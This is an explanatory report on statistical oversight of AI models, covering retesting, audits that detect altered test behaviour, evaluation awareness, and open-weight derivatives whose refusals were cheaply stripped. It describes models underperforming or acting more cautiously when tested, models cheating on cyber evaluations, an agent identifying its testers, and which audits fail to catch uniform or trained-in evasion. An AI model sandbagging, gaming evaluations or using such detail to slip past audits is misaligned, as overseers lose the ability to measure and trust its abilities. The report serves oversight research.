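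Small tests also need a rule that accounts for repeated comparisons. An overseer who compares 50 models with their baselines every month, using the ordinary 95% limit, makes 600 comparisons a year and should expect about 30 false alarms. If each alarm led to a full assessment, the overseer would soon run out of staff or start to ignore the alarms.

Cost limits how often evaluators can retest a model. At $100 per agent task, a round of 700 tasks would cost $70,000. According to UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. The paper's stopping rule, developed by Pilditch, can reduce the cost of a round and doesn't require a calibrated question bank. Evaluators can also apply it to old results to see how many runs they could have saved. But it doesn't reduce the need for varied questions.

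An overseer can use a cheap signal to decide when to pay for a full ability test. The hourly one-letter request from Chauvin and colleagues' study costs almost nothing and can serve as that signal wherever the provider discloses token probabilities. A sensible plan would also include a full test after every declared change and a fixed maximum interval between full tests.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives only indirect support for retesting a model's ability about every three months. It recommends that outside assessors work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly, but this recommendation mainly concerns how companies monitor, secure and align the models they use internally.

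Testing should also begin before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently, outside evaluators often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the most severe risks can arise during that use. Earlier tests would also show how quickly ability was rising during development.

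### Three audits that catch different changes

A model's ability can stay almost the same while its behavior changes in important ways. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, tested three audits that need only ordinary access to a hosted model.

The first is person-fit, which measures how improbable a pattern of answers is for a model of the estimated ability. The evaluator calculates the log-likelihood l of all the answers and compares it with what the response model predicts:

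l_z = (l − E(l)) / SD(l)

E(l) and SD(l) are the expected value and standard deviation of the log-likelihood. A strongly negative value means the answers fit the response model badly. Suppose a test has ten easy questions of difficulty −2 and ten hard ones of difficulty 2. An AI model that gets exactly ten right has an estimated ability of 0 under the Rasch model, whichever ten they are.

| Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Estimated ability | l_z |
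|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5.3 |

The ability estimate cannot distinguish these three models, but the person-fit statistic l_z can. The study flagged models with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, which included 10% of 171 genuine models. If l_z followed a standard normal distribution, a common textbook assumption, the 10% cutoff would be −1.28. An auditor using that cutoff would have flagged fewer genuine models but missed more altered ones.

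The test cases were models instructed, as described earlier, to be as cautious as possible during the evaluation. The instruction affected only some questions in two variants and all questions in a third. At the 10% false-alarm setting, person-fit flagged 28 of 31 runs (90%) in one of the first two variants and 29 of 30 (97%) in the other. It flagged only 11 of 31 (35%) in the third, because a model that is more cautious on every question looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

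Comparing the model's current ability estimate with its historical one catches this kind of change. With a 40-question test, the comparison flagged 84% of the runs in which every question was affected. It would be poor at finding selective changes, which typically moved the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35 logits. Using the comparison and the person-fit audit together caught 94% to 97% of the runs in each variant. The combination produces at least as many false alarms as person-fit alone, so its false-alarm rate is 10% or more.

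The third audit compares a model's individual answers with its earlier ones, which the study calls a response fingerprint. It can tell models apart even if their abilities match. Among 8,911 pairs of models, 40-question tests separated all but 41 on at least one of the eight benchmarks, yet the models in those 41 pairs typically disagreed on 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. Of the 41 pairs, 24 were versions or sizes of a model from the same company. Those pairs are the most like a silent update, so the overall success rate of 99.5% probably overstates how well ability tests detect updates.

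A fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows how often an unchanged model's results differ when it answers the same questions again. The typical rate was 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier scored the responses, but 25% on TruthfulQA, where the score depended on similarity to reference answers. The researchers collected new answers to 500 questions from each of 16 endpoints and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. Two catalog entries differed from each other slightly less than each differed from itself across repeated runs, which suggests that both served the same weights.

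One endpoint had clearly changed, because it disagreed with its own TruthfulQA answers from two months earlier on 33.6% of the questions, while the rate expected from repeated sampling of that endpoint was 2.0%. An auditor comparing the 33.6% with the typical rate of 25% would have found it much less striking, so each endpoint needs its own baseline. Auditors also need an ability estimate to tell whether the change made the model more or less truthful, because the fingerprint doesn't show this.

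| Audit | What the auditor needs | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-fit | Calibrated questions | Unusual behavior on some of the questions | A similar change on all questions |
| Ability shift | An earlier ability estimate | A broad rise or fall | A selective change or a swap for an equally able model |
| Response fingerprint | Earlier answers and the usual rate of self-disagreement | A different model of similar ability | Whether the change was for better or worse |

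The detection rates come from small samples. With 28 detections in 31 runs, the 95% interval is 75% to 97%, even if the runs were independent. All of the altered models were following an instruction, and none had been trained to evade detection. The researchers warn that models with such training might be harder to catch.

The models in the study's test cases behaved more cautiously than usual on a safety test, where caution raises the score. The study calls this sandbagging, though the term usually means deliberate underperformance. The results are direct evidence about models that appear safer than they are, but weaker evidence about models that hide a capability. Those models would have to fail questions they could answer, which would probably produce a different pattern of answers.

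A person-fit flag doesn't prove that a model is deceptive. A model that has memorized some hard questions or can't produce the required answer format may also give an improbable pattern of answers. If an auditor checks 100 models and 3 of them behave selectively, person-fit would flag about 3 of those and about 10 of the honest ones, so most flags would be false. The right response to a flag is to read the model's answers and test it again.

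### When a model recognizes the test

One of the three reasons Apollo Research gives for not relying on tests of the final version is that models may recognize a test and behave differently. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite initial countermeasures. This shows how much a model can learn about who is testing it, but not that the agent changed its behavior.

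In July 2026, the institute also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating makes a model's ability estimate too high, and deliberate underperformance makes it too low.

Holding back is the most serious problem for a capability threshold, because an overseer who clears a model treats the top of the confidence interval as an upper bound on its ability. Suppose a model's true ability is 2.0 but it answers as if its ability were 1.0. After 100 well-chosen questions, the interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. After 10,000 questions, it runs from 0.96 to 1.04, so the longer test only makes the overseer more confident in the wrong answer.

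A capability estimate is therefore better read as evidence of a lower bound on what a model can do, provided the evaluator has ruled out cheating and leaked questions. To claim that the model can do no more, the evaluator needs other evidence that the model was trying, such as similar performance after training or with better tools intended to improve it. The same caution applies to the audits above, because a clean person-fit result shows only that the answers form an ordinary pattern.

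Holding back on tests can also distort the measured change between versions. If two versions hold back by the same amount, the difference between their estimates may still be about right. But if only the newer version recognizes the test and holds back, a real gain in ability can show up as no change or even a decline. An unexplained fall in measured ability after an update therefore deserves almost as much attention as a rise.

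Even a model that isn't deliberately underperforming can score below its ability if a test stops it too early. UK AISI has found that tests with fixed limits on computation can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially with newer models. Keeping the same token limit makes two rounds comparable in one sense, but it can hide part of the improvement if the new version makes better use of extra computation. Evaluators can keep the old limit for continuity and also test both versions with a higher limit on a sample of the tasks.

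### What practitioners still find hard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties that practitioners report. NIST published the report in March, and it draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. It collects experts' views and does not measure how common each problem is.

Several of the problems concern detecting change. Participants asked how to establish a baseline for performance, how large a deviation should trigger a review, and how to tell when a model has become stale. One said that people who monitor AI systems ignore uncertainty in their measurements. The calculations above can answer part of this. An overseer can use the launch estimate as the baseline, decide what size of change matters, and work out how many questions it takes to detect a change that large.

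Some other problems cannot be addressed with a question bank. When people use a model for real work, a reliable record of the right answer is often missing, or late and very expensive to obtain. Some effects appear only after long observation, and logs that would help may contain private information. A model's ability on a fixed test can also stay the same while its performance in use worsens because people have begun to ask it for different things. Overseers therefore need incident reports and studies of real use as well as ability estimates.

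Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and whether to do it on set dates or in response to events. One participant noted that outside evaluations are often done only once. This makes change much harder to measure, because the next evaluator may not have the earlier questions, answers or settings.

Official guidance is still at an early stage. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 12, 2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier models, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but is not seeking to impose requirements. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as addressing gaps that appear during training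 and evaluation cycles.

Rao and colleagues also ask when retesting should stop, for instance once more powerful models are in use. A model that has fallen behind the frontier may no longer matter under a rule that compares models with the best ones. But if the rule sets a fixed ability threshold, the overseer should keep testing the model as long as people can use it, because a new scaffold or a silent update can still take it over the threshold.

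## Overseeing open-weight models that others alter

If a hosted model does badly in a retest, its provider can withdraw it or restore the previous version. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall open weights after releasing them, and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards through fine-tuning. People who alter a copy usually have no duty to report it, because the EU's rule on modifiers rarely applies to changes that take little compute. They also make far more derivatives than an overseer could fully test.

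The original weights stay fixed, so an evaluator can retest them at any time. Derivatives are harder to monitor because the overseer will never examine most of them.

### How many derivatives there are and where they come from

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them. The largest group of models there descends from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, more than Meta's and Google's models have combined.

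Testing each of those derivatives on 40 questions would take 4.5 million answers. If a short question costs one cent to run, the answers would cost about $45,000, plus the expense of loading each model. With agent tasks at $100 each, the total would be more than $450 million.

Laufer and colleagues linked fine-tuned models to the base models they were made from and found family trees that vary widely in size and shape. Models in the same family resemble one another in recorded traits such as license and language. Derivatives tend to have shorter documentation than their parents, and more of it comes from templates or automatic generation. An overseer who relies on this documentation to decide which derivatives to test will therefore often learn little.

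*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 7% of downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. Testing base models and their direct derivatives could therefore cover most downloads.

The maker of a derivative model may also not disclose its origin. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that Anysphere had built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) presents a method for checking whether one model descends from another. Its tests included fine-tuned and merged descendants of small Llama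 and Qwen models. For language models two rounds of fine-tuning apart, it tested siblings (models with the same parent) in place of grandparents and grandchildren, so the evidence for longer chains of descent is indirect.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) found that results from related models help to predict a model's performance, so it is useful to know a model's parent. One of the paper's experiments used 143 models descended from Qwen 2.5-7B, with 105 for fitting the predictions, 20 for tuning them and 18 for testing them.

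### How far alteration moves refusals and ability

An open-weight model's refusals are cheap to remove. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the technique. One technique altered the weights. In *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026) reports that the altered model refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Altering the weights took about $4,400 of computation, and Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

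A fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 12% is a drop of 4.2 logits. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. The House committees report a similar fall, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, and the same cost of $4,400, so they are probably describing the same experiment.

This is why CAISI calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse. It tested the model with its refusals intact and measured only what people could get by prompting. The refusals probably had little effect on the estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability, because the model did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building exploits. It did refuse some sensitive biology requests, so a test of its biology capabilities would need a version that doesn't refuse.

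Raising a model's ability seems to be harder. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release in August 2025. They trained one version for biology, with web access, and another for hacking, then compared both with other open and closed models. Both versions did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" level in the company's framework. They may have slightly raised the biological capabilities available in open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

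Further training by a large developer can achieve much more than this. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and Z.ai attributes all the gains to additional training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In one of the Anthropic tests that Vonk describes, models had to take full control of open-source programs; GLM-5.2 never succeeded, while GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the tasks. In another, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release, managed 56, a difference that chance could easily explain.

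Few outsiders have Z.ai's resources, so GLM-5.3 is better evidence of how capable a base model can become than of what an ordinary modifier will do with it. An overseer most needs to know how much a small, skilled team could raise a model's ability in one dangerous subject. The gpt-oss study comes closest to measuring this, but it covers only one model family, which is now more than a year old.

### Testing before the weights are public

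The approach that requires the least testing is to test the base model once and add a margin for possible gains from fine-tuning. This also covers derivatives that nobody has made yet, but the margin is hard to choose.

Suppose the threshold on a hacking scale is 2.0, and that earlier fine-tunes in this subject gained 0.4 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A margin of 0.4 would be far too small, because an attacker can pick the strongest derivative. If 200 people fine-tune the model and their gains follow a normal distribution, the largest gain will be about 0.4 + 2.75 × 0.3 = 1.2 logits. The base model would then have to be below 0.8, and lower still to allow for errors in the test. A margin that large will hold back some models that fine-tuning would barely have improved.

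Alternatively, the developer can test a deliberately strengthened version of the model, as OpenAI did, and measure the gain instead of assuming it. Suppose that version has an estimated ability of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.2. If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as restricting a model needlessly, the safety margin from the earlier table is 0.33 and the model passes. For open weights the ratio should probably be higher, since nobody can undo the release. At a ratio of 1,000 the margin is 0.62, and the developer would have to hold the model back.

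The result depends on the testers' skill and effort. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) notes that the company used its own "field-leading training stack", which few attackers could match. A developer with less skill, or less desire to find a problem, would produce a weaker version and a more reassuring estimate. A regulator could set a minimum budget for the attempt or give the job to an outside team. The result also becomes outdated as training methods and scaffolds improve. Evaluators can repeat the exercise on the same weights each year. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but it could still warn defenders.

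OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what was already public, and found that on most biology evaluations another open-weight model scored at or near its level. This comparison is reasonable for a single release but is a poor rule for a long series of them, because small gains add up. If each new model is only 0.2 logits above the best open one before it, ten releases raise the level by 2 logits, though no single release looks important. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are.

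Few developers do this kind of testing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the research organization RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 and found that one had been evaluated using all four practices, while most had been evaluated using none of them.

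### Which derivatives to sample

After release, an overseer can test a sample of derivatives. Sampling by downloads directs testing toward widely used models, which suits risks that grow with use, such as those from a popular model that no longer refuses harmful requests. But download counts measure use only roughly, because a company may download a model once and then serve it to many people. Airbnb, for example, runs customized Qwen models in a support assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to the House report.

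Sampling by subject works better than sampling at random for finding rare dangerous models. Suppose 10 of the 113,000 Qwen derivatives are dangerous. A random sample of 200 has less than a 2% chance of including any of them. If all 10 are among 1,000 derivatives whose descriptions mention hacking or biology, a random sample of 200 from that group has an 89% chance of including at least one.

That calculation assumes that model descriptions are honest and informative. Someone who trains a model for an attack has no reason to label it, or to upload it at all. The overseer should also sample models labeled for related subjects, such as programming. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai set out to build a better programming agent and also got a model that is very good at finding security flaws. A sample limited to models labeled as hacking tools would miss a derivative that gained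 the skill in the same way.

### Why the top estimate in a large sample is misleading

When an overseer tests many derivatives, some can seem more able than their base by chance alone. Suppose 200 derivatives all have the same ability as their base. Each gets 40 questions that it has an even chance of answering correctly, so each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.32 logits. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 200 will be about 2.75 standard errors above zero on average. The top derivative will therefore seem about 0.9 logits more able than the base on average.

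With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the overseer flags every derivative that scores more than 0.41 logits above the base. On average, that means flagging 20 of the 200, all wrongly. Raising the cutoff to 1.1 logits would reduce the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it would miss a derivative that had really gained one logit about six times in ten.

The overseer can reduce the exaggeration by shrinking each estimate towards the base model's ability:

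adjusted gain = measured gain × τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true gains among derivatives of this base, which can be estimated from the test results. If the 200 measured gains have a variance of 0.14, and chance accounts for 0.32² ≈ 0.10 of that, then τ² is about 0.04. The formula multiplies every measured gain by 0.04/0.14, or 0.29, so a gain of 0.9 becomes about 0.26. If all the derivatives are equal in ability, the variance will be close to 0.10, τ² will be close to zero, and nearly all the adjusted estimates will return to the base's level.

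Shrinkage gives better estimates for ordinary derivatives, but it can hide a large gain in a dangerous ability. A derivative that somebody has fine-tuned for hacking, with a true gain of 1.5 logits, would typically get an adjusted gain of 0.43. The formula attributes most of the measured gain to chance because gains that large almost never happen among the derivatives in its group.

Allowing for two groups of derivatives from the start is safer. If 98% vary around the base with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a strengthened 2% have gained about 1.5 logits, give or take 0.5, then a derivative with a measured gain of 0.9 has roughly a 10% chance of belonging to the strengthened group. At a measured gain of 1.5, the chance is 98%. Because the 2% is a guess, the overseer should use these figures to decide which derivatives to test again, not to impose a restriction.

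The most direct remedy is a second test with new questions, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over. The table compares four plans for 200 derivatives, assuming the evaluator knows the base model's ability and uses questions matched to that ability.

| Plan | Questions in total | Unchanged derivatives flagged | Chance of catching a gain of 0.5 | Chance of catching a gain of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
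| 40 questions each | 8,000 | 20 | 61% | 95% |
| The same, then 40 new questions for those flagged | 8,800 | 2 | 38% | 91% |
| The same, then 400 new questions for those flagged, with a stricter cutoff | 16,000 | 0.2 | 61% | 95% |
| 80 questions each, with a much stricter cutoff | 16,000 | 0.2 | 20% | 89% |

The last two plans cost the same and raise equally few false alarms, but the one with a long second test detects three times as many of the smaller gains. A short second test is good value if the overseer cares only about large gains.

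### Tests by hosting platforms and large deployers

Public samples leave out derivatives that companies make for their own use. To cover those, an overseer could require the platforms that host models and the companies that deploy them on a large scale to run a short test, since both already have the weights and the hardware. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that organizations that run an open-weight model themselves also take on the monitoring and security testing that a provider would otherwise do. A 40-question test would add little to that work.

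The rule would need a minimum size, to spare hobbyists and small firms. A cutoff DoorDash used could serve as the minimum. When the House committees asked about its use of Chinese models, DoorDash counted a deployment as "non-trivial" if computing and serving cost at least $5,000, and by that definition it had deployed 25 Chinese model families. If a large company can produce such a list on request, a legal duty to keep one seems practical.

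A secret question bank would soon leak if thousands of companies were given the questions. The overseer could instead run the test itself on weights that the deployer submits, or give each deployer a different set of calibrated questions. Neither option would cover criminals who run an altered model on rented hardware, and for them the tests before release matter most.

### Who should answer for a derivative

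The original developer is the only party that can act before the weights spread, and it knows the model best. But it can't control what thousands of other people later do with the model, and making it liable for all of it might end open releases. Modifiers choose the changes, so they seem responsible for them, but many are anonymous or have no means to test anything. Vonk calls someone who removes a model's refusals and posts the result "a third party answerable to no one". Deployers are easier to find and can afford a test, though they may not know what an earlier modifier did.

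Z.ai spent two weeks on safety work before it published the weights of GLM-5.3, while Anthropic wrote that the model came without meaningful safeguards. Vonk observes that both accounts can be true, since others could remove whatever refusals Z.ai had built in.

Ability estimates offer one way to divide responsibility between a model's developer and those who modify it. Suppose a base model is at 1.2, the developer's strengthened version reached 1.7, and a derivative later tests at 2.4. The developer could foresee an ability of 1.7 and should be responsible for releasing a model that could reach it. The modifier would be responsible for the other 0.7. This division requires a precise test. If the estimate of 1.7 has a standard error of 0.2 and the derivative was tested on only 40 questions, chance could explain the whole 0.7, whereas 400 questions would be enough to tell whether the difference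 is real. Responsibility for removed refusals is simpler to assign. Every developer now knows that others can remove refusals cheaply, so the developer should be responsible for that too.

### The House committees' proposals

*China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) examines how Chinese open-weight models get into American products, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere as case studies. The House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the report on November 20, 2026, after an investigation that began in April. By the committees' count, Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year. The Homeland Security Committee compares the models to Huawei's network equipment but considers them harder to trace, because people can rename and adapt a model and pass it on inside other products.

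The committees' 12 recommendations fall into five groups, one of which is headed "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the main proposals include a standard for recording where a model came from and an AI bill of materials, which lists the AI components in a product. The committees also want systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a ban on using them in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

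With a record of origins, an overseer would know which base to shrink an estimate towards, and which products to check when someone finds a danger in that base. DoorDash told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, so finding the affected products early would matter. But origins alone would not be enough to judge ability, because two products that list the same base may differ by more than a logit in hacking, and one of them may no longer refuse harmful requests. A useful entry would also give the version, a digital fingerprint of the weights, and the date and result of the last test.

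The proposed bans depend on where a model was made, so they would not cover derivatives of American open-weight models, however capable those derivatives became. Besides ability, the committees cite security flaws and economic dependence on China, neither of which an ability estimate measures.

### Whether restrictions cost more than they save

Opponents of restrictions first cite the benefits of open weights. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) compares them to open-source software, which gave American engineers a shared foundation to build on, and argues that a strong open ecosystem encourages competition and gives people more control over their technology. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that open models also help security, because independent researchers can inspect them and reproduce one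 another's findings, and a power company can run them without sending sensitive data to a provider. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's release, accept that its abilities can benefit defenders too.

American restrictions might also fail to remove the danger. The highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Rules that applied only to American developers would push users further towards Chinese models, and attackers would keep the weights they already have.

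*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that calls for bans look weaker because nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its weights came out. This is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but a month is short, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no provider logs for investigators. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That case involves a different model, and it doesn't show what the attacker could have done without an AI model.

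Supporters of restrictions counter that a release cannot be undone and that removing a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects to the reported exemption of open models from the White House framework, which it attributes partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. Nvidia has a financial interest in open models because it sells the chips that run them. According to CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the concerns about Chinese models and said that excellent open-source models "should be used".

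The evidence is too thin to justify a general ban, which would give up large, well-documented benefits to prevent harms that few people have yet observed. The exemption from testing is harder to defend. Waiting a month for a test of a strengthened version would only delay its use, but a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it. Only the most capable open models would need that test. Even the Washington Examiner piece, which supports the exemption, calls for developers to provide capability evaluations that others can reproduce, fingerprints of the weights, and details of fine-tuning.

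American law can't make a developer in Beijing delay a release. CNAS has proposed that the Department of Commerce publish a risk assessment of each Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. CAISI took three weeks to assess GLM-5.2, so meeting that deadline would mean preparing the questions, hardware and fine-tuning methods beforehand. The assessment would still come after the first downloads, but it could reach defenders and buyers before most of them had built anything on the model.
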